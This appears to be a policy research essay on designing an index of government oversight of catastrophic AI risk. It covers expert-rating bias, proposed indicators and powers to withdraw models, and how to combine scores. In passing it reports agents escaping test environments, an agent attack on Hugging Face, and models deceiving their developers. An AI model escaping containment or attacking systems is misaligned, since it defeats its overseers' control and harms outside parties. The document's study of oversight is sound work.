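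Comparing the scores with known history is a rougher check. For freedom from political killings in the Netherlands, the raw averages have such wide error margins that the range for the Nazi occupation overlaps with the range for every other period since 1900. V-Dem's model places the occupation clearly below the other periods, which fits the historical record.

Neither test deals with a mistake that all the experts share. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Little and Meng raised the possibility of such a mistake in measures based on expert judgement, which show democracy declining worldwide over the past decade. They looked instead at facts such as how often ruling parties lose elections and whether leaders evade term limits, and found little sign of a decline. They suggest that alarming news coverage may have made experts harsher. V-Dem's model can't correct for that, they point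 out, because it assumes that each expert's standards stay the same over time. They also accept that leaders may have switched to subtler methods that only an expert would notice.

Knutsen and colleagues, who work on V-Dem, replied that general gloom among experts should have lowered scores nearly everywhere. But between 2012 and 2022, V-Dem's main index fell clearly in 32 countries, rose clearly in 11, and showed no clear change in more than 100. They also checked whether experts had lowered their old ratings. Fewer than 1.4 percent had changed any old rating on a given question since 2019, and those who did weren't consistently more pessimistic.

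The first of these results is good evidence against a uniform worldwide bias, but experts could still have become harsher mainly on countries in the news. The second is weaker evidence because few people revise old answers. Knutsen and colleagues concede that the model probably couldn't adjust if all the experts on a country became stricter together.

They argue more persuasively against the alternative, which is to score countries by fixed rules. A rule that counts a country as democratic if its name includes the word "democratic" would give every researcher the same answer, but it would wrongly classify North Korea as a democracy. They also find that two thirds of the indicators in Little and Meng's index are poorly scaled, so a country can become much less democratic and still get the top score. Counting AI laws to measure control has the same defect, because a country's control over AI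 can weaken without lowering the count.

The best evidence so far on expert bias comes from an experiment in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 334 of V-Dem's experts, about a fifth of those working on the 2024 round. Of these, 88 percent thought democracy had declined worldwide. About half of the experts, chosen at random, answered the question about the world before the questions about their own country. If pessimism about the world affects how experts judge their own country, this group should have been more negative about their own country than the others.

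| Trend in the expert's own country (0 = large decline, 1 = large improvement) | Own country first | World first | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 0.35 | 0.31 | −0.04 (−0.11 to 0.02) |
| Restaurant quality | 0.71 | 0.63 | −0.08 (−0.14 to −0.02) |

Thinking about the state of the world made the experts more pessimistic about restaurants but had no clear effect on their view of democracy. Marquardt and colleagues conclude that experts can keep the general mood from affecting judgements about their own subject. That is slightly too strong, because the interval for democracy includes an effect as large as the one for restaurants (−0.08). Nearly all of these experts also already believed in the global decline, so the experiment tests only the effect of reminding them of it.

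The other part of the study suggests that shared pessimism has a small effect on V-Dem's ratings. Marquardt and colleagues compared the experts' opinions with their V-Dem ratings, then predicted how the ratings would look if the experts were as optimistic about the world as they are now pessimistic. The typical change in a rating since 2012 moved from −0.03 to 0.04, on a scale from −1 to 1. Little and Meng consulted on the design of the study, but all of its authors have an interest in the answer. In *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, their response to critics, Little and Meng wrote that they had wanted to start a debate, not to settle the question.

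### A question about stopping a training run

A publisher could put this question to experts on each state that hosts a frontier developer:

*Suppose the body that oversees frontier AI finds strong but disputed evidence that a model in training at a leading domestic developer could help someone cause mass casualties. As things stood on 1 October 2026, what would that body most likely do within seven days?*

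1. Nothing, or there is no such body.
2. It would ask the developer to pause, but would not order it to.
3. It would order a pause if senior political leaders approved.
4. It would order a pause on its own authority.

The answers describe actions because words such as "weak" and "fairly strong" would depend more on each expert's own standards. The date is there because the right answer may change by December.

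Here is a vignette that should fall near the threshold between 2 and 3:

*State V has an AI office with 60 staff and the legal power to suspend a training run for 30 days. It has never used this power. Last spring its testers found that a model in training at the country's largest developer gave useful help with making a pathogen. The company disputed the result. The director of the office wanted to order a suspension, but the economy minister asked her to wait. Two days later the company agreed to pause for ten days while it repeated the tests.*

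A strict rater might answer 2 because the office never gave an order, while a lenient one might answer 3 because the director was ready to act and only needed the minister's consent. Their answers would help in interpreting the same two raters' scores for France or South Korea.

The scale ranks an independent regulator above one that needs political approval, even though a regulator that needs approval might stop a model just as fast in a state whose leaders decide within hours. A separate question about speed would help, and so would pilot interviews with experts on China.

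A harder problem is that answering the question requires a forecast. V-Dem's experts can base their answers on past events, such as the disappearance of an opposition politician. Very few governments have had to decide whether to stop a frontier model, and the United States issued its order on Fable 5 only after the model's release. Expert coding can turn forecasts into a consistent number, but it can't make the experts better at forecasting.

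### Fifteen states and very few experts

V-Dem draws on more than 4,200 experts, many of whom have rated over a century of their country's history. An index of frontier AI oversight would have very little data, because perhaps ten to fifteen states host frontier developers or control the supply of chips, and hardly any had a policy on frontier AI before 2023. On a four-point scale, the software would have to use that data to estimate four values for each expert (b and three thresholds) and one for each state or vignette.

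| Design for 15 states, one question | Answers | Values to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 75 experts, each rating one state | 75 | 315 |
| The same, with six vignettes each | 525 | 321 |
| 20 experts, each rating all 15 states | 300 | 95 |
| The same, with six vignettes each | 420 | 101 |

In the first design, the scores would depend almost entirely on the starting assumptions. One advantage of having so few states is that a well-read specialist could plausibly rate all of them. That specialist would know less about each state than a local expert does, so the best panel probably includes some of both. Pemstein and colleagues are also studying whether to ask experts which of two cases is better, which is easier than choosing a category. Fifteen states make only 105 pairs, so a small panel could compare them all.

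It may still be unrealistic to expect five well-informed and independent experts per state, because many specialists have worked for or advised the governments they would rate. Anonymity would also protect these experts less than it protects V-Dem's. If only ten people understand an agency and its officials know them all, the officials could guess who gave it a score of 1.

These experts also tend to read the same reports and attend the same conferences. Little and Meng worry about a media echo chamber among democracy experts, many of whom live in the United States. Gorokhovskaia (2024), who directs research at Freedom House, disputes that this describes its analysts. The worry would be much harder to dismiss for experts on frontier AI.

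No statistical model can remove an outlook that every expert shares. Suppose every expert raises every threshold by 0.5 after a frightening incident such as the attack on Hugging Face. The strict rater now has thresholds of 0, 1 and 2, and lowers a state at z = 0.7 from a 3 to a 2. The same rater would also have given a 2 if the thresholds had not changed and the state had fallen to z = 0.2. Since this is true of every rating of every state, we cannot tell from the ratings alone whether the experts became stricter or oversight became weaker.

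Vignettes can help separate the two if the publisher has experts rate the same ones in each edition. If ratings of State V also fall, the experts have become stricter, because the text hasn't changed. But vignettes don't help when experts share a mistake about the facts. If they all wrongly believe that a regulator is timid, they will rate State V correctly and the real regulator too low.

Secrecy makes shared mistakes more likely. V-Dem's model treats the experts' errors as independent, so it counts agreement as evidence of accuracy. If five experts on a state all rely on the same newspaper article, they provide about as much information as one expert. By the formula above, the standard deviation should then be at least 0.71, but the software would use 0.41.

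A former official who knows what really happened might rate a state lower than the other experts do. Knutsen and colleagues explain that the model gives less weight to experts whose ratings move in the opposite direction from their colleagues' ratings. That is sensible when the outlier is careless, but here it would discount the only person with inside knowledge. A publisher should therefore print the individual ratings where this wouldn't expose anyone, ask what each expert relied on, and accept "I have no basis for judging" as an answer. If most experts on a state choose that answer, the state should get no score.

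Oversight of AI can also change faster than an annual survey can track. V-Dem lets experts date a change to a particular day, but its yearly figure averages the whole year. A state at z = 1 until the end of June and at −1 afterwards would get about 0, which describes neither half. An AI index would do better to publish the value on a fixed date and repeat a few questions every three months.

Frequent rounds would wear out a small panel, and replacements for the experts who leave would bring different standards. V-Dem partly addresses this by having new experts rate five widely spaced years of their country's past, starting with 1900, along with recent years, so that they judge the present against the same history as their colleagues. For frontier AI, the dates would have to be a few months apart.

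## What would a catastrophic-risk index contain?

Expert panels are expensive and hard to staff, so the ten indicators proposed here for an index of catastrophic-risk control rely on them only for questions that documents can't answer. No publisher has adopted this list. It draws on laws passed by late 2026 and on bills still under debate at that time.

### Ten indicators

Each indicator is scored from 0 to 4. A regime scores 0 if it has nothing the indicator describes, and 1 if it relies on voluntary promises or on powers created for other purposes. The table shows what earns a 2 and a 4, and a 3 falls between them.

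| Group | Indicator | What it asks | Evidence that counts | Earns 2 | Earns 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Risk frameworks | Must developers plan for catastrophic risks and follow the plan? | Statutes, published plans, penalties | Developers set their own thresholds | A regulator sets minimum standards and enforces them |
| Prevent | Security of model weights | Must developers protect weights from theft? | Security standards, results of test break-ins | Developers must describe their protection | They must meet a standard, and outsiders test it |
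| Detect | Information | Can officials make developers hand over information? | Statutes, requests, fines | Only reports listed in the law | Anything relevant, and officials check the answers |
| Detect | Testing body | Can a public body test models before release? | Staff numbers, budget, dated test reports | It can demand access after release | It has guaranteed earlier access and reports to someone who can act |
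| Detect | Independent audits | Must outsiders check developers? | Audit reports, auditors' contracts | Auditors use the developer's own plan | Auditors use a public standard, and officials see the full report |
| Detect | Incident reporting | Must developers report failures? | Reports compared with press and court records | Only after serious harm | Near misses too, within 72 hours |
| Detect | Whistleblower protection | Can staff safely warn officials? | Statutes, court cases, interviews | Some employees | All staff and contractors, with remedies that work |
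| Stop | Power to restrict a model | Can officials delay, restrict or withdraw it? | Statutes, orders, exercises | See the next scale | See the next scale |
| Recover | Emergency plans | Has the government practiced its response? | Dated exercise reports, repairs made afterwards | A written plan for AI emergencies | Yearly exercises that include developers |
| Recover | International notification | Does the government warn other countries? | Agreements, logs of warnings | Agreements with a few countries | A binding deadline that officials have tested or met |

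The EU has the broadest power to obtain information. As the European Commission's *Article 91* sets out, the Commission can demand the documents that the AI Act requires developers to keep, and anything else it needs to check compliance. The power took effect on 2 August 2026, and the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

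Later events show why an index should give full marks only when officials check the answers. In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from test environments. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies do report incidents, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. An open letter summarized by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* asks the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims, for example about their computing use and test results.

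Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can also evaluate a model through its interface or source code, and the Commission can appoint outside experts to do so. But the article doesn't require a test before release. Even a test before release may not settle much. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic says it worked with the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. The Commerce Department still suspended the model days after its release.

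American state laws are the best models for several other indicators. The California, New York and Illinois laws share one core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to publish a plan for catastrophic risks and follow it. It defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers choose their own danger thresholds, so this law would earn a 2 for risk frameworks once it is in force.

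Of the three states, only Illinois requires a yearly independent audit, starting in 2028, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, but will mostly check whether the developer followed its own plan. Officials can ask for the auditor's report, though the developer may black out trade secrets and security details.

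The details matter most for incident reporting. Illinois gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*. But Illinois requires developers to report stolen model weights or loss of control only if it leads to death or injury. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developers, but not during tests designed to bring out that behavior. A lawyer could therefore argue that OpenAI would not have had to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

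The Illinois act's special whistleblower protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents. An engineer who notices a danger while doing other work would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. The indicator therefore covers all staff.

Few AI laws deal with emergency exercises or international warnings. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that members of the US House of Representatives launched a caucus that month to respond rapidly to AI incidents, but its task is to find out the causes and inform Congress. Nuclear law has a better precedent for warnings. When a radioactive release could affect other countries, a 1986 convention adopted after the Chernobyl disaster requires the country where it happened to notify them. A similar convention for AI could have shortened the roughly three months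 that Australia waited to learn of the intrusion into its Medicare portal, but only if the developer had told its own government.

### Who can withdraw a model?

Governments have begun to acquire the power to restrict a model, and one has used it, so this power can illustrate how the scoring would work in practice.

| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | No law that officials could plausibly use |
| 1 | Only general powers over emergencies, security or trade, which officials have not used to withdraw a frontier model |
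| 2 | General powers that officials have used to get a frontier model withdrawn, or an AI law with serious gaps |
| 3 | A law written for AI that lets officials restrict or withdraw a released model, with penalties for refusal |
| 4 | The same, plus the power to stop training or internal use, which officials have used or rehearsed |

The EU earns a 3 for the European Commission's powers over developers. Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission ask a developer to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The only condition is that this be "necessary and appropriate". If the developer refuses, Article 101 lets the Commission fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million.

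A stricter coder could give a 2. The Commission has not used the power, and a rich developer could pay the fine and keep selling while it challenged the decision in court. The Commission must also adopt detailed rules for fining cases, and the AI Office's procedural rules were still in draft in October, according to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026).

The EU should not get a 4 yet, because the AI Act may not let the Commission act on a model in testing until the model escapes. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers believe the Act doesn't apply to models still in testing. A Commission official told the outlet's source much the same, but added that the Act would apply if a model got out of its test environment and affected the EU market.

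The United States has used a much less suitable power. The letter of 12 June required Anthropic to get a license before any export or transfer of Fable and Mythos, including to foreigners on its staff, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The legal basis was most likely the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). That law lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a license for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to ensure compliance. The Future of Life Institute writes that similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model.

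The United States is coded 2 because the government used a general power to get a frontier model withdrawn. A strict coder could give it a 1, because the government barred only foreigners and the company chose to switch the models off for everyone. The distinction would matter for an unreleased model, because a similar order could lock out a developer's foreign engineers while its American engineers could presumably continue the training.

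None of the other American measures raises the code. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and legally unenforceable, as NDTV Profit reported that month. The state laws rely mainly on fines. The maximum fine in Illinois for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.005 percent of revenue for a company with revenue of $20 billion.

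Coders could still disagree about two of the three states. New York's attorney general may seek injunctions as well as fines, according to a JD Supra article that predates the law's final amendments. If that provision survived, a court might order a developer to hold back a model until the developer complied. In Illinois, large developers may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement. The filing mostly covers ownership and contact details, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, but some coders might still count the requirement as a license. Both laws take effect in January 2027, so neither counts before then.

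Congress may soon change the United States' scores on such an index. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill was still in committee in late November. A Senate draft would also let the government block unsafe models but would override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Passing that draft could raise the country's score for stopping a model but lower its scores for audits and risk frameworks.

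The UK has no statute written for frontier models. The nearest substitute is probably the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets ministers ban specified activities for up to 30 days if an emergency is under way or about to begin. Ministers have not used it against an AI developer, so the UK gets a 1. A coder who doubts that disputed test results would count as an emergency could give the UK a 0.

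China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, let regulators suspend a service if the provider commits a serious breach or refuses to correct one. That supports a 3. A 2 is also defensible, because the measures mainly cover content and data and don't apply to research and development that a company doesn't release to the public. Giving a 4 on the belief that Chinese officials can halt any domestic project with a phone call would require evidence that they have done it or practiced it.

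| Regime | Code | Plausible range | On a scale of 100 | Main point of dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 3 | 2–3 | 50–75 | Does an untested power backed by fines count in full? |
| United States | 2 | 1–2 | 25–50 | Did the government withdraw the models, or did Anthropic? |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0–1 | 0–25 | Would an emergency law cover a suspected danger? |
| China | 3 | 2–4 | 50–100 | How much can officials do outside the written rules? |

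These codes describe late 2026, and lawyers from each country should check them before anyone relies on them. The UK comes last or joint last under any reading within these ranges, but a publisher could not yet rank the other three.

The scale also ranks the EU's unused power above an American power that took effect within a day, because it gives more weight to law than to practice. A reasonable coder might do the reverse. A publisher could avoid the problem by giving two marks for this indicator, one for what the law allows, where the EU would lead, and one for what officials have shown they can do, where the United States would lead.

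### Scoring that limits compensation

The next step is to combine the indicators without letting good reports make up for a missing power. Take two regimes with scores for preventing, detecting, stopping and recovering. The first has 90, 90, 10 and 90, and the second has 65 on all four. Their ordinary (arithmetic) averages are:

first regime: (90 + 90 + 10 + 90) / 4 = 70

second regime: (65 + 65 + 65 + 65) / 4 = 65

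The first regime wins, although it can hardly stop anything. A geometric mean multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root:

first regime: (90 × 90 × 10 × 90)^(1/4) = 52

second regime: (65 × 65 × 65 × 65)^(1/4) = 65

This change reverses the order. The United Nations made the same change to its Human Development Index in 2010, partly so that high income could no longer fully make up for poor health or schooling.

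The geometric mean also changes what a government gains by improving. If the first regime raises its 10 to 20, its overall score rises by 9.8 points. Raising one of its 90s to 100 adds only 1.4 points. With the arithmetic mean, either step adds 2.5 points, so a government would pick the easier one.

The indicators should be sorted into their four groups before anyone applies the formula. If a regime scored 90 on nine of the ten indicators and 10 on the power to restrict a model, a geometric mean of all ten would be 72, which would hide the weakness. How to combine scores within a group depends on whether its indicators can replace each other. Audits, incident reports and whistleblowers can to some extent, because one may reveal what another missed, so an ordinary average is acceptable for detection. A good risk plan can't replace the security of model weights, because it doesn't stop a thief,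 so the lower of the two scores is the better choice for prevention.

A single zero makes the geometric mean zero. A publisher can avoid this by setting a minimum score, but the result then depends heavily on that minimum, and no fact about AI determines what it should be. With scores of 60, 60, 60 and 0, a minimum of 1 gives a total of 22 and a minimum of 10 gives 38.

Minimum scores are easier to explain. A publisher could require at least 50 in every group before describing a regime as having basic control, whatever its average. To account for disagreement between coders, it would compare the whole range of scores with the minimum. On the codes above, the EU and China meet a minimum of 50 for stopping a model and the UK doesn't. The result for the United States is uncertain, because only the top of its range reaches 50. If the minimum were 60, the results for the EU and China would be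 uncertain too.

The total needs a range as well. Suppose a regime scores 60 in each of the other three groups. With the American range of 25 to 50 for stopping a model, its total is between 48 and 57, and with the EU's range of 50 to 75, it is between 57 and 63. Real totals would be less certain, since every group has a range. A rater model can estimate these ranges when experts supply the codes, but for codes based on statutes it is simpler to print the highest and lowest codes that trained coders gave. These totals exclude exposure weights.

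### How to check the scores

A sensitivity test takes little effort. The publisher recalculates the results with different weights, floors and minimums, leaves out each indicator in turn, and swaps one coder's answers for another's. It then publishes only the claims that still hold across these tests.

Emergency exercises can test whether the ten indicators are the right ones. Organizers could send a government a realistic but invented report, late on a Friday, that a model in training had helped testers design a pathogen. They would measure how long the report took to reach someone with authority, how long that person took to decide, and whether the developer could stop training. The publisher should record beforehand what results it expects based on the scores. If a regime that scored 75 on stopping a model took nine days and one that scored 25 took an afternoon, the scale would need to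 change.

The June order was an unplanned exercise of this kind. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. and complied the same day. The company says the letter did not specify the danger and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow way around the safeguards. On this account, the American system issued the order quickly but explained it poorly, and a fair exercise would score both the speed and the explanation.

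Governments perform better when they know an exercise is coming, so some exercises should be unannounced. Many governments would refuse to publish the results, but they might accept an outside observer who released only the response times and a pass or fail grade.

Reviews after real incidents can find gaps that a reading of statutes would miss. For example, sponsors introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach at Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The breach began inside a test with an unreleased model, so OpenAI might not have had to report it under the bill. A reviewer who applied the bill to the breach would have noticed this, while a coder who only read the text might have given it high marks for incident reporting.

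The same kind of review would lower the EU's code for incident reporting, because the Commission had to learn of some cases from journalists.

### The case against building one

A score can create false confidence. The Future of Life Institute concluded that AI companies' stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice", and governments' statutes may be no more reliable. A minister whose country scored 75 could tell the public that the danger was three quarters under control, when the score showed only that the law had most of the right clauses. Minimum scores and plain descriptions reduce this risk, but they can't remove it while even the best available regime has never faced a serious test.

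Governments are also likely to game the index, as happened with the World Bank's business ranking. The scales reserve the top mark for powers that officials have used or practiced, which discourages laws that exist only on paper. But a government might issue a needless order or stage an easy exercise to earn that mark.

The Fable 5 case illustrates that worry. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the outcome, argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. Just Security reports speculation that the government was singling out the company, which the Department of War had labeled a supply chain risk in February. If the order was a mistake or a reprisal, an index that rewarded its speed would reward an abuse of power. Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe models, but through a legal process that is open, fair and based on technical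 facts. A separate score for published reasons and court review would help, and the EU would do well on it because the Court of Justice can cancel EU fines.

Experts also disagree about what good oversight looks like. In the new Congress, Democrats favor guardrails but are divided over licensing and liability, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, and the Trump administration has opposed binding safety mandates. If an index's makers give points for mandatory frameworks, they take a side in that dispute. They can say so and publish their reasons for each indicator, but they can't make the choice neutral. Many people would object to letting an official halt a training run, but few would object to rehearsing an emergency or protecting model weights from theft.

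A publisher could avoid several of these problems by leaving out the total and printing the ten scores with their ranges. Readers would see at once that the EU can demand documents and that the UK would have to rely on an emergency law. The publisher would not have to choose a floor or defend weights, and a good audit rule could not offset a missing power. But the index would get less attention, because a government can ignore ten separate scores more easily than a place near the bottom of a list. Some news outlets would also calculate their own averages, probably with equal weights and with high scores fully offsetting low ones.

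A first edition is better off without a total score, despite that drawback. Trial coding of one indicator leaves three of the four regimes impossible to rank, and a total would add nine more sets of disputes while hiding them behind one number. A publisher that wants a headline could report how many regimes clearly meet the minimum in all four groups. It could add a total later if exercises showed that regimes with higher scores acted sooner and on better evidence.
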